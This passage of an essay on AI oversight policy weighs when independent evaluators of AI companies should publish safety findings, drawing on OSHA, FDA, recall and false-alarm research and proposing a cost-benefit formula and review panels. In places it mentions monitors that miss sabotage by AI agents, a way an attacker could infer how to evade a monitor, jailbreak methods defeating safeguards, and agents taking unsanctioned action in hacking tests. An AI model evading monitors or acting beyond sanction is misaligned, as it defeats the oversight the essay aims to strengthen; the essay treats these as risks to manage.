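A seller that ignores the regulator will probably ignore bad publicity too, so these warnings have to work through customers and online marketplaces. They can also come late. By November 2026, when CPSC told owners of HAIARA power banks to stop using them, it had received hundreds of reports of fires, explosions, burns and property damage (Phillips, 2026, *Own a HAIARA power bank?*).

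Manufacturers have begun to object. In August 2026, Product Safety Letter reported, their national association told CPSC that the agency should have a set procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a warning on its own. The association represents companies that CPSC might name, but the request is reasonable. An AI evaluator should likewise write down how much evidence it needs before it warns the public, if only because the company it names will ask.

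### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best measurement of how publicity about one company changes the behaviour of others comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press.

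*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so other employers had no reason to expect the publicity. Johnson could therefore compare later inspection findings at workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with findings at workplaces near employers just below it.

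Workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of a publicised employer had 73% fewer violations. An inspection reduces violations at later inspections of the same workplace by 28% to 48%, according to earlier research that Johnson (2017) cites in a draft of the paper. Publicity about a nearby employer thus seems to have improved compliance more than an inspection does. Serious accidents also became less common.

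In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft estimated 40 or more, so the figure is sensitive to the method of calculation. The larger number comes from adding up smaller improvements over a wide area. Johnson (2022) reports that similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one, and Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) quotes him as saying that about 311 inspections of such workplaces follow a release. Three-quarters of 311 is about 230, close to the published estimate.

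The 210 figure doesn't apply to an AI evaluator, because it depends on there being hundreds of similar workplaces nearby, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. The 73% figure is more relevant, but Johnson found that employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). This is probably because publicity gave workers an argument against their employer that only those with bargaining power could use. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were healthy.

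Employers may also have improved because the news reminded them that OSHA could inspect them next. The contrast between strong and weak unions suggests that this was not the main reason. If it had been, the findings would apply less to AI evaluators, who can't threaten anyone with an inspection.

### What the public hears from the company

The effect of a warning also depends on what people would learn without it. Usually the alternative is a statement by the company, and one study shows how much such statements can leave out.

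When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a new drug in its current form, it sends the manufacturer a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For decades the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public knew only what the manufacturer chose to announce. Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them, dated from August 2008 to June 2013, with the companies' press releases. They published the results in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors* (2015).

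| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters after which the company issued no press release | 11 of 61 |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 |
| Individual FDA statements that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Demands for a new trial of safety or efficacy that the company disclosed | 19 of 32 |
| Reports of higher death rates among treated patients that the company disclosed | 1 of 7 |

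The 14% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a press release has no room for every technical objection in a long letter. The omissions in the last row are harder to excuse. Six of the seven companies didn't mention a higher death rate, which is about the most important thing a regulator can find.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would release new ones promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publishing them. Nobody has yet measured whether companies now write franker press releases, but investors and doctors can check the releases against the letters. Because the FDA plans to publish the letters routinely, a company can't complain that it has been singled out.

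AI companies can be similarly selective, as the gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report showed, though that gap was much smaller. An evaluator estimating what a warning would add should compare its finding with what the company has told the public. A warning adds little if the company has already published the substance. If the company has said nothing, or has said something the finding contradicts, the warning may be the only way for outsiders to find out.

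### Low response, fatigue, false alarms and panic

Most people don't respond to product recalls. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of the products covered by its recent recalls, but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products were stock that shops and distributors still held. The 6% is probably too low, because many people throw away a cheap product without claiming a refund, but even a rate several times as high would be poor.

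Months after the Rock 'n Play was recalled, for example, a consumer group surveyed 376 licensed childcare facilities in three states. One in ten of those that cared for babies under a year old was still using inclined sleepers, as the House Committee on Oversight and Reform noted, and many had not heard of any recall. In January 2023 CPSC and Fisher-Price announced the recall again because at least eight babies had died in the Rock 'n Play since the first announcement.

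Low response to a warning should matter much less for most AI models, because they run on the company's own servers. When the company fixes a safeguard, every user gets the fix at once, including those who never heard the warning. The recall figures are a better guide to downloaded models, whose users have to choose to install a safer version.

People also tire of warnings that turn out to be wrong. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with between 12% and 29% more expected deaths. The study is observational, so other differences between places may explain part of this, but Simmons and Sutter controlled for the most obvious ones.

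Results from computer security are less discouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, many of which result from harmless configuration mistakes. But users of both browsers clicked past at most about a quarter of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites. People apparently still pay attention to warnings that are usually right.

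AI evaluators have issued too few warnings for people to have grown tired of them. But the public also hears alarming claims about AI from many others, including some who sell it, and may not distinguish a tested finding from a prediction. Evaluators can help by using the word "warning" only for findings that somebody can act on.

A false alarm can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In June 2008 the FDA warned Americans not to eat certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. By the time investigators traced the outbreak mainly to peppers from Mexico, tomato growers had lost more than $100 million by their own estimates. An evaluator could make a similar mistake if a model behaves badly only because of a flaw in the test. The company would lose sales that a retraction might not win back, and customers might move to a model that nobody had tested.

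Panic is rarer than officials tend to fear. Disaster sociologists have found for decades that most people behave fairly sensibly when they learn of a danger. Bank runs are a partial exception, because withdrawals that are sensible for each depositor can together cause the bank to fail. A warning that describes a risk badly can also lead people to act in ways that harm them.

In October 1995 the British drug safety committee announced that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about one woman in 7,000 a year to two, but many women heard only that it had doubled. They stopped taking the pill, even though pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. The following year, England and Wales had about 13,000 more abortions than the year before.

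The same could happen with AI. If an evaluator announces that a model's safeguards against misuse have failed, a hospital might switch off a diagnostic tool built on that model, even though the failure doesn't affect diagnosis and the tool catches tumours that doctors miss. The warning should therefore give the absolute size of the risk, if the evaluator knows it, and say who doesn't need to act.

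### When the people in danger are not customers

Parents who owned a Peloton treadmill were both the customers and the people with the most reason to worry. With AI, these are often different people. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims may never have heard of the company, and the company's customers are in no more danger than anyone else. Some customers may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer of their requests.

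Johnson's finding about unions is therefore the most worrying one for AI evaluators. Even workers, who were in direct danger and dealt with their employer every day, got nothing from publicity unless they had bargaining power. People outside an AI company have less power over it than those workers had over their employers. An evaluator should therefore ask who has power over the company and might use it on behalf of strangers. The company's researchers might, since they are few and competitors would readily hire them. So might an insurer that would have to pay for the damage, or a government department that buys the model. If the evaluator can't name anyone, it should assume the company will respond slowly.

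The people who could protect outsiders directly need more technical detail than the public should have. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders more carefully, for example, and a power company can disconnect a vulnerable system. An evaluator can often warn them privately, so it shouldn't count the protection they provide as a benefit of public disclosure unless publicity is the only way to find them.

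Lurie's result, by contrast, should hold whoever is in danger, because it concerns what companies choose to say about themselves. If anything, an AI company has less reason than a drug company to be frank when the danger is to people who will never buy its products, because fewer of its customers will ask about it.

For a danger to outsiders, the estimate depends mainly on how much sooner a public warning would make the company act. Suppose a weak safeguard creates a 1% risk of a serious attack each month, and the company would take six months to repair it after a private warning alone. The total risk over those months would be about 6%. If a public warning cut the repair time to two months and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to about 2%.

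But a warning may also attract attackers, even if it leaves out the technical details. If it doubled the monthly risk, the total over two months would be about 4%, which is still an improvement. If it tripled the monthly risk, the total would be back to 6%. In general, a warning that is certain to speed up the repair helps only if it raises the monthly risk by a smaller factor than it cuts the repair time.

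The company may also ignore the warning and take the full six months at the doubled risk, for a total of about 12%. If each response is equally likely, the expected risk is about 8%, which is worse than if the evaluator had said nothing in public. The warning is worthwhile only if the chance that the company will respond is above 75%. That is a high threshold, given how many sellers have not cooperated with CPSC. But if the evaluator can word the warning so that it raises the monthly risk by only a tenth, a chance of about 14% is enough.

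## Deciding whether to go public

An evaluator may know roughly how much access it would lose by publishing and how much harm a warning would prevent, but it still has to compare the two. It will find little guidance. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to a company's board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body, but they leave open which criteria should trigger each step. Overseers in other fields have each settled part of the problem. Their rules suggest six questions, which the evaluator should answer in this order:

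1. How severe is the harm? The Red Cross reserves public condemnation for major violations.
2. How sure is the evaluator? Section 6(b) makes the product safety commission check its facts before it names a manufacturer.
3. Has private escalation failed, or is it too slow? American audit firms have 12 months to fix their quality control before the criticism becomes public.
4. Can anyone act on the warning? Parents could unplug a Peloton treadmill, but the public could do little with Senator Wyden's warning about a secret interpretation of a law.
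5. Will a less revealing statement do? Project Zero names a faulty product within a week but holds back the technical details.
6. Who takes the decision? The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee needs a two-thirds vote.

The question of access comes after severity and confidence because a team that starts by asking what publication would do to its access may talk itself into thinking that the harm is smaller or the evidence weaker. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) warns that bias can influence which evidence experts notice and pursue, even when they don't intend it. Forensic scientists have had to build safeguards against this because expertise and good intentions did not prevent it. A simple safeguard is to write down and date the answers on severity and confidence before anyone brings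 up access.

### Answering the questions

Severity depends on how many people the problem could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The evaluator should judge a problem by what it could plausibly lead to, even if it has done no harm yet. For example, a monitor that failed to detect an agent deleting test files might also fail to detect one deleting a hospital's records. Charnock and colleagues expect disputes over near misses, which a company may want to leave out of a report because they did no harm.

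An evaluator's confidence in a finding depends on where the evidence came from. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An evaluator can therefore be quite sure of a failure it has reproduced with its own tests, but should be less sure of a conclusion drawn from the company's figures.

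An oversight body that is too unsure of a finding to publish it can often be surer of a narrower claim. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid result, so that a company can't do well in an assessment by withholding information. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a monitor misses most sabotage, and can't be more certain because the company won't share its logs. The evaluator shouldn't announce that the monitor fails. But it may be almost certain that the company hasn't shown that the monitor works, and customers who believe otherwise would want to know.

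Private escalation has failed if a deadline passes without an adequate repair, or if the most senior people the evaluator may approach refuse to act. It is too slow if the harm could occur before it works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publishing their findings, which is fair as long as that time is limited.

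Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who visit only occasionally may not find out until their next review whether the company has fixed the problem. Kalkar and colleagues say the evaluator should check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

The evaluator should be able to name who could act on a warning and what they could do. For example, banks could stop a company's AI agents from making payments until the company repairs their monitor. Saying that the public will be better informed is not a good enough answer unless the company has misled people, who could then at least stop relying on what it told them. If a short notice would lead to the same action as a full report, the notice is usually better.

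When serious harm is imminent, the evaluator should skip some of these steps, as section 6(b) allows for urgent dangers. A workable trigger would be a realistic chance of death, serious injury or large irreversible damage before private escalation could finish. The evaluator would then warn the company and the people in danger at the same time, on weaker evidence than it would normally want. One designated person could decide, and a panel could review the decision within days. The evaluator should still check that someone can act on the warning and leave out anything that would help an attacker. It needs to put this exception in its contract beforehand, because urgency alone won't override a confidentiality agreement.

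### Putting the answers into one sum

The evaluator can combine these answers with its estimate of lost access in a single rule. It should publish when

p·H·(w − s) − (1 − p)·F − M − a·V > 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the finding is right |
| H | Harm if nobody does anything |
| w | Share of that harm that publishing would avert |
| s | Share that private pressure alone would avert |
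| F | Cost of a false alarm |
| M | Harm from the details the evaluator publishes |
| a | Added chance of losing access because of publication |
| V | Value of that access |

The term p·H·(w − s) is the extra harm the evaluator can expect to prevent by publishing instead of relying on private pressure. From this, the rule subtracts the expected harm from a false alarm, the harm from publishing the details, and the expected loss of access. H, F, M and V must be in the same unit, though it hardly matters which one.

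Some of these quantities are easy to get wrong. If the news alone is likely to attract attackers, w should be lower. M should include only harm from the details themselves, because counting the same attack in both w and M would tilt the result towards silence. V is the value of the access to the public, which may be much less than its value to the evaluator. The public loses little if an equally capable evaluator would take over and speak up when necessary.

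The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator is 80% sure that a company's monitor misses a common kind of sabotage by AI agents. If nobody acts, the harm would be 1,000 points. Publishing would avert half of it, and private pressure alone would avert a fifth. A false alarm would do 50 points of harm, and the published details would do 30. Publishing would also raise the chance of losing access, which is worth 400 points, by 40 percentage points.

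The extra harm averted is 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.3, or 240 points. Against this, the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.2 × 50, or 10, the details cost 30, and the expected loss of access is 0.4 × 400, or 160. The result is +40, so the evaluator should publish, though not by a wide margin. Changing one or two of the invented numbers at a time gives these results:

| Case | Change | Extra harm averted | False alarm | Details | Lost access | Result |
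|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 240 | 10 | 30 | 160 | +40 |
| Company is fixing the problem | s = 0.45 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 160 | −160 |
| Law guarantees access | a = 0.05 | 240 | 10 | 30 | 20 | +180 |
| Summary instead of full report | w = 0.48, M = 5 | 224 | 10 | 5 | 160 | +49 |

If the company is already fixing the problem, publication is a clear mistake, even though the monitor is just as dangerous as before. The evaluator would risk its access to prevent harm that the company was about to prevent anyway. The evaluator needs good evidence that s is 0.45, such as a tested partial repair or a cancelled deployment, because a company that intends to do nothing can also promise a fix.

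A law that guarantees access makes publication much easier to justify, but only if it guarantees access for the evaluator that publishes. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028 according to Kalkar and colleagues, won't give auditors that guarantee, because a developer can replace an auditor that criticises it.

The summary makes the warning a little less effective, a loss of 16 points, but avoids 25 points of harm from the details. Both versions have a positive result, so an evaluator that checked only the full report would publish it and miss the better option. An evaluator should calculate the result for each version it might realistically publish and choose the version with the highest.

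With the other starting numbers unchanged, the result is zero when a is 0.5, since 240 − 10 − 30 = 200 and half of 400 is also 200. The evaluator therefore only has to judge whether publication would raise the chance of losing access by more than 50 percentage points. For a measured criticism by a well-known evaluator, the starting guess of five to fifteen points is far below that and would give a result between +140 and +180. The 0.4 in the example would suit a finding that exposed the company to lawsuits.

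The result is more sensitive to s. The case for publishing disappears if private pressure would avert 25% of the harm instead of 20%, or if p falls below about 0.69. An evaluator with a day to spare would often do better finding out whether engineers are working on the repair than arguing about how annoyed the company would be.

A positive result doesn't give the evaluator permission to publish. If a contract or secrecy law forbids publication, the result is a reason to take the finding to someone who may lawfully hear it.

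### Why weighing each case separately favours silence

Future access nearly always looks more valuable than the current finding. The next model will be more capable, so its problems will probably matter more, and the evaluator can imagine finding almost anything in it. The current finding is limited and open to dispute. The same will be true next year, so an evaluator that weighs each case on its own can have a sensible reason to stay silent every time.

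A small change to the example shows the mistake. If publication would add 60 percentage points to the chance of losing access, the expected loss is 240 points and the result is −40, so the evaluator stays silent to protect access worth 400 points.

One way to value the evaluator's access at 400 is to assume that the evaluator will find one comparable problem next year and publish, averting half the harm (0.8 × 1,000 × 0.5). But if next year's sum also comes out at −40, the evaluator will stay silent again, and private pressure will avert only a fifth of the harm. Its access is then worth 160, and the expected loss from publishing now is 96 points. The result is +104, so staying silent now makes sense only on the assumption that the evaluator would publish next time.

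The company's reasoning makes things worse. Suppose a repair would cost it $30 million, and publicity about an unrepaired problem would cost it $100 million. If the company ignores the warning and expects the evaluator to publish with probability q, its expected loss is $100q million. The repair therefore saves it money only if q is above 0.3.

If the evaluator has published after only one in ten ignored warnings, the company may estimate q at 0.1. Its expected loss from ignoring the warning is then 10, so it waits. If the evaluator usually publishes after ignored warnings, the company makes the repair and the evaluator has nothing left to publish. So an evaluator may publish fewer alarming reports when companies believe it will go public.

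In general, q has to exceed the cost of the repair divided by the cost of the publicity. If a repair means delaying a major release and costs 150, even certain publication won't be enough. The evaluator would then need help from someone who can impose a larger cost, such as a regulator or a big customer.

The company must also gain something by making the repair. If the evaluator publishes the same criticism either way, the company has little reason to pay for the repair. Regular reports can still provide a reason if they do the company less harm once a problem is repaired. Suppose a repair costs 30, and the company loses 20 from a report that describes a repaired problem and 100 from one that describes an unrepaired problem. The repair then reduces the loss from publicity by 80, so it is worth making even though the company knows that a report is coming.

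Following through on a warning also makes later private warnings more effective, a benefit the formula leaves out. If publishing now raised s from 0.2 to 0.45 for one comparable finding later, private pressure would avert another 200 points of harm. The later finding might be at a different company that had watched the episode, so the evaluator could benefit even if the first company expelled it. But other companies might refuse to let the evaluator in, and it should include that possibility when it estimates lost access.

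All this assumes that companies calculate in roughly this way, and there isn't yet enough evidence from AI to confirm that they do. No AI evaluator appears to have published a finding because a company missed an agreed deadline, so companies have little experience to use in estimating q.

### Fixed rules and discretion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward C. Prescott (not the Prescott who wrote about bank supervision) described the general problem in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. But people know that once the houses are there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to build flood defences there, nobody would build, and it would have no one to protect.

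An evaluator that decides case by case is in a similar position. It may sincerely intend to publish when the deadline passes, but the company knows the evaluator will by then be thinking about the next model. A public rule that it will publish unless the company has made the repair is more believable, because the evaluator would have to break its word to stay silent.

Fixed rules have drawbacks. AI evaluators keep finding kinds of problems that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. A company can learn exactly where a threshold lies and stay just below it, or make a repair that satisfies the wording of a rule but does little to fix the problem. A rigid rule could also force an evaluator to publish when a repair is two days away, or when even a short description would help attackers find the flaw.

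It is probably better for the evaluator to publish on a set date, with narrow exceptions if a repair is nearly complete, new evidence has weakened the finding, or publication would itself create a serious danger. Each exception would need a written reason and an expiry date. If only the details were dangerous, the evaluator would publish a version without them.

Fear of losing access should not normally be one of the exceptions. The evaluator should account for access when it writes the rule, using the formula with typical values to decide which kinds of finding it will publish by default. It is then considering many future cases, and no company is pressing it for leniency. If the rule doesn't cover a finding, the evaluator can apply the formula to that finding directly.

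It might still allow an exception when publication would almost certainly end access that nobody else could replace, but it should set the threshold in advance. With the invented numbers, the exception would require an added risk of more than 50 percentage points. Anyone who invoked it would have to record their estimate and the evidence for it.

Evaluators already apply written criteria to companies' redactions. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. An evaluator could apply the same standard to the findings it withholds. Before it started work at OpenAI, Transluce took a step in this direction by announcing what it expected to publish.

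The rule does more good if companies can see whether the evaluator follows it. Once a year, the evaluator could report, without naming anyone, how many deadlines passed without an adequate repair and how often it then published. Companies could estimate q from this record instead of from the evaluator's reputation.

### Who should decide

The team that worked inside the company understands the finding best, but it also has the most to lose by publishing. If the company withdraws access, the team's members lose a project they have spent months on, and perhaps the goodwill of people they like. METR acknowledges the social ties that Gyges objects to, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Even if everyone is honest, such ties make it harder for the same person to investigate a company and decide whether to publish findings that could embarrass it.

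Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who aren't embedded should periodically review the findings of those who are. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by sending disputes about a finding to a panel of qualified evaluators who took no part in the original work, and paying the panel from a reserve in a common evaluation fund. They adapted the idea from the British financial regulator's power to order an independent expert review of a firm. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the assessment record.

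Their panel would settle whether a finding was sound, and an evaluator could use a similar panel to decide whether to publish it. The embedded team would estimate how severe the harm was, how likely the finding was to be right and what the details might reveal. The panel would question those estimates and then decide. Someone outside the team should use the log of past requests and refusals to estimate the risk to access, since the team has a reason to exaggerate that risk.

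A separate panel has weaknesses too. Its members don't lose their own project if the company expels the evaluator, so they may be too willing to publish. They also know less about the company and may take longer to decide. The evaluator can reduce the first problem by choosing members who care about its future work, such as former evaluators with no current dealings with the company. It can reduce the second by having the team present the case in person.

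Companies will object that every extra reader might leak their secrets. They already fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

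The evaluator should name the panel's members in the access agreement and bind them to the same confidentiality terms. If it waits until it has a serious finding to set up a panel, its contract may forbid it to tell the members anything. The members can often decide without seeing the most sensitive material, because they need to know how often an attack succeeds and who could use it, but seldom how it works.

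The voting rule should depend on whether the company's deadline to respond has passed. Before the deadline, the main danger is a rash decision, so it is sensible to require a two-thirds majority to publish. Afterwards the main danger is delay, so the panel could require the same majority to withhold the finding. On a five-member panel, either decision would take four votes.

A government tester can also set up a panel, but the panel couldn't overrule a minister or declassify anything unless the law changed. Its recommendation would at least leave a written record, which an inspector general or a legislative committee could later ask to see.

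### Objections to the rule

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. If experts can't agree on H to within a factor of ten, a result of +40 looks like false precision.

That is a good reason not to treat the result as a measurement. But an evaluator that refuses to use numbers still has to choose between publishing and staying silent, and it will rely on the same guesses without writing them down. Using numbers at least lets people see what they disagree about. If two panel members disagree about whether the company will fix the problem, they can ask for its repair schedule, which is more productive than arguing about whether the evaluator is being "responsible".

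The evaluator should also try a range of values. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9, s between 0.1 and 0.3, and a between 0.1 and 0.6, with the other numbers as before, the result ranges from −170 to +285, so the calculation doesn't show whether to go public. More evidence might make the answer clear. If the evaluator confirmed that engineers had stopped work on the repair, so that s was 0.1, and repeated its tests until it was 80% sure, the result would be +40 even if a were 0.6.

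People can also adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want. This is harder if two people make the estimates separately, before either knows the result. The evaluator could keep the estimates and publish them once the danger has passed, so outsiders could see whether it tends to exaggerate.

A different problem arises when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose H is 1,000,000 and the finding has only a 1% chance of being right. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the extra harm averted is 3,000 points and the downsides total about 240. Under the rule, the evaluator should then publish a finding that is 99% likely to be wrong, and an evaluator that did this regularly would soon lose all credibility.

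Part of the answer is that the other numbers should grow too. If AI could cause a catastrophe, access to the next model might help to prevent one, and published details might help to cause one. Multiplying V by 1,000 as well makes the expected loss from losing access 160,000 points, and the result becomes strongly negative. In such cases the result depends on the ratio between very small probabilities, which nobody can estimate well, so the evaluator shouldn't rely on it to decide for or against publishing.

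The evaluator should require a minimum standard of evidence for any public claim, however large the harm. It seems reasonable to require that the claim be at least more likely true than false. The standard should be much lower for a confidential warning to a government, because the government can investigate further and a false alarm would do little harm. The severity of the harm would then determine how quickly the evaluator escalated and how high it went.

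The floor should apply to the claim the evaluator makes. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic, it isn't confident enough to announce that the model can. But it may be certain that several of its tests gave worrying results, that the company hasn't explained them, and that it puts the risk at about 30%. If private escalation has failed, it should say all of this publicly, because a 30% risk is far too high to keep quiet about.

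The hardest objection to answer is that companies will pick evaluators that publish less. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October 2026, according to two people who knew about the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its arrangements. Evaluators it has worked with before decide what they publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports.

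The companies also have a growing choice of evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It has good reason to use several, since few evaluators have expertise in both biology and computer security. But if one evaluator publishes whenever a deadline passes and another never does, a company with something to hide can choose the one that never publishes.

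Such a company gives up the credibility it would gain by inviting a known critic. When METR's team moved into Anthropic, Boero (2026) reported the news to French readers in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, under a headline that included the claim that the company could not silence the team.

That reply depends on people knowing which evaluators are critical, and many customers won't know this. Changing how companies hire evaluators would work better. Besides standard terms, Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the decision about who pays from the decision about who evaluates. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests such changes can make auditors much more honest.

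Legislators have only started to set rules for organisations that evaluate AI systems. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers of AI systems but doesn't require any company to use one. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If licences required evaluators to publish unresolved findings, a company couldn't avoid publication by switching evaluators.

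Until such a law exists, an evaluator that follows the rule will probably lose some work to competitors more willing to stay silent. It should include that risk in its estimate of a, and use the full value of V if its replacement would stay silent. Publishing may still be right. With the starting numbers, access is worth 400 points to an evaluator that is prepared to publish and 160 to one that isn't, so promising silence to keep access reduces the value of that access by 60%.

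## Choosing how much to say, and when

An evaluator that decides to publish a finding can release anything from one sentence to a full technical account. More detail helps readers check the finding and act on it, but attackers and competitors can read it too. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Form of disclosure | What readers can do with it | What attackers or competitors gain |
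|---|---|---|
| Statement that a concern exists | Ask the company about it | Attackers get a hint about where to look |
| Severity rating | Decide how urgently to ask, or whether to pause use | Attackers learn which product is worth the effort |
| Results pooled across unnamed companies | Prepare for the general danger, or argue for new rules | Very little |
| Named summary | Change supplier, restrict a use, press the company | Attackers learn the target, and competitors get a sales argument |
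| Full report | Check the reasoning and disagree with it | Attackers may piece together a method, and competitors may learn how the company works |
| Technical detail after a repair | Test other systems for the same weakness | A method that may still work on models nobody has repaired |

A bare statement is most useful if it names the company and the product. Otherwise suspicion falls on every company the evaluator works with, and none of them has to respond.

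A severity rating helps only readers who know what the grades mean. Software flaws have a widely used scale from 0 to 10, but no scale for AI findings is as well established. An evaluator could define each grade by what customers should do. "High" might mean that they should restrict use of the product this week, and "moderate" that they should ask the company for a repair date.

AISI published a good example of a named summary in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI explained that the network had no active defenders, so the test couldn't show whether the model would defeat good security. It also advised organisations to install security updates and control who has access to their systems.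 The owner of a neglected network could act on this advice. Attackers learned which model to try to obtain, but not how to carry out any of the 32 steps.

An evaluator can also publish a short account and a full report together. AISI did so after its July 2026 hacking tests, in which agents took action against real people and organisations. It released a 35-page technical report alongside the public summary, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The people most likely to find a mistake will read the full report, even though few customers will.

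Technical detail is mainly for engineers at other companies, who can use it to test their own models. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. Publishing such a method is much riskier than publishing a software flaw after a patch, because one AI company's fix doesn't protect other companies' models.

### Information hazards in a draft

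*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different audiences. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as other governments' testers, can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough to understand and assess the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse the model.

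ISED would hold back test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and anything that amounts to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It would also hold back a large share of ordinary test questions, because companies may end up training their next models on them.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps some of its tasks private and gives developers only summary scores on them, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks. To decide what is too dangerous to publish, it checks material against a refusal set called BioTIER or consults academics, civil society groups and governments, so the decision doesn't rest on one researcher's instinct or on the company's wishes.

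Keeping methods secret also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only "a select portion" of its results. That protects the tests, but outsiders have to trust that AISI designed them well. As a compromise, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked a dataset and, if necessary, publishing invented examples in place of the real questions.

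Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a notice reveals that a monitor fails on very long tasks, and the company's own manual states how much text the monitor reads at once. An attacker could combine the two to work out how to evade the monitor. Before publishing, the evaluator should give the draft to a colleague who doesn't know the method, along with the company's public documents and a capable AI model, and ask them to reconstruct the attack. If they succeed within a day or two, the evaluator should remove more detail from the draft. AISI studied a similar problem in October 2026, when it tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information.

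### What pooling hides

AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered five models that AISI called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The Green model complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions when testers simply asked. When testers used basic attacks, the models AISI reported on answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

Outsiders didn't know which products AISI had tested, or whether they were the latest versions, as Tech.eu noted in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so the company behind the model labelled Green could strengthen its safeguards. Green's customers didn't know which product it was, so they couldn't avoid it or complain about it.

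AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 review of two years of testing, raised the same problem in a more serious form. It compared two unnamed models' safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to break, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation. The amount of effort and money the company had put into its defences mattered most.

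Public pressure might correct this kind of weakness, because a company can change how much it spends on safeguards. But readers couldn't tell which company to press. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report was published partly to build trust and promote openness, and AISI also uses its findings in its everyday work with companies. That work may have led the weaker company to improve, but outsiders can't check without knowing which company it was.

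AISI's August 2026 account of its hacking tests shows how much difference names can make. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to divide those runs by model:

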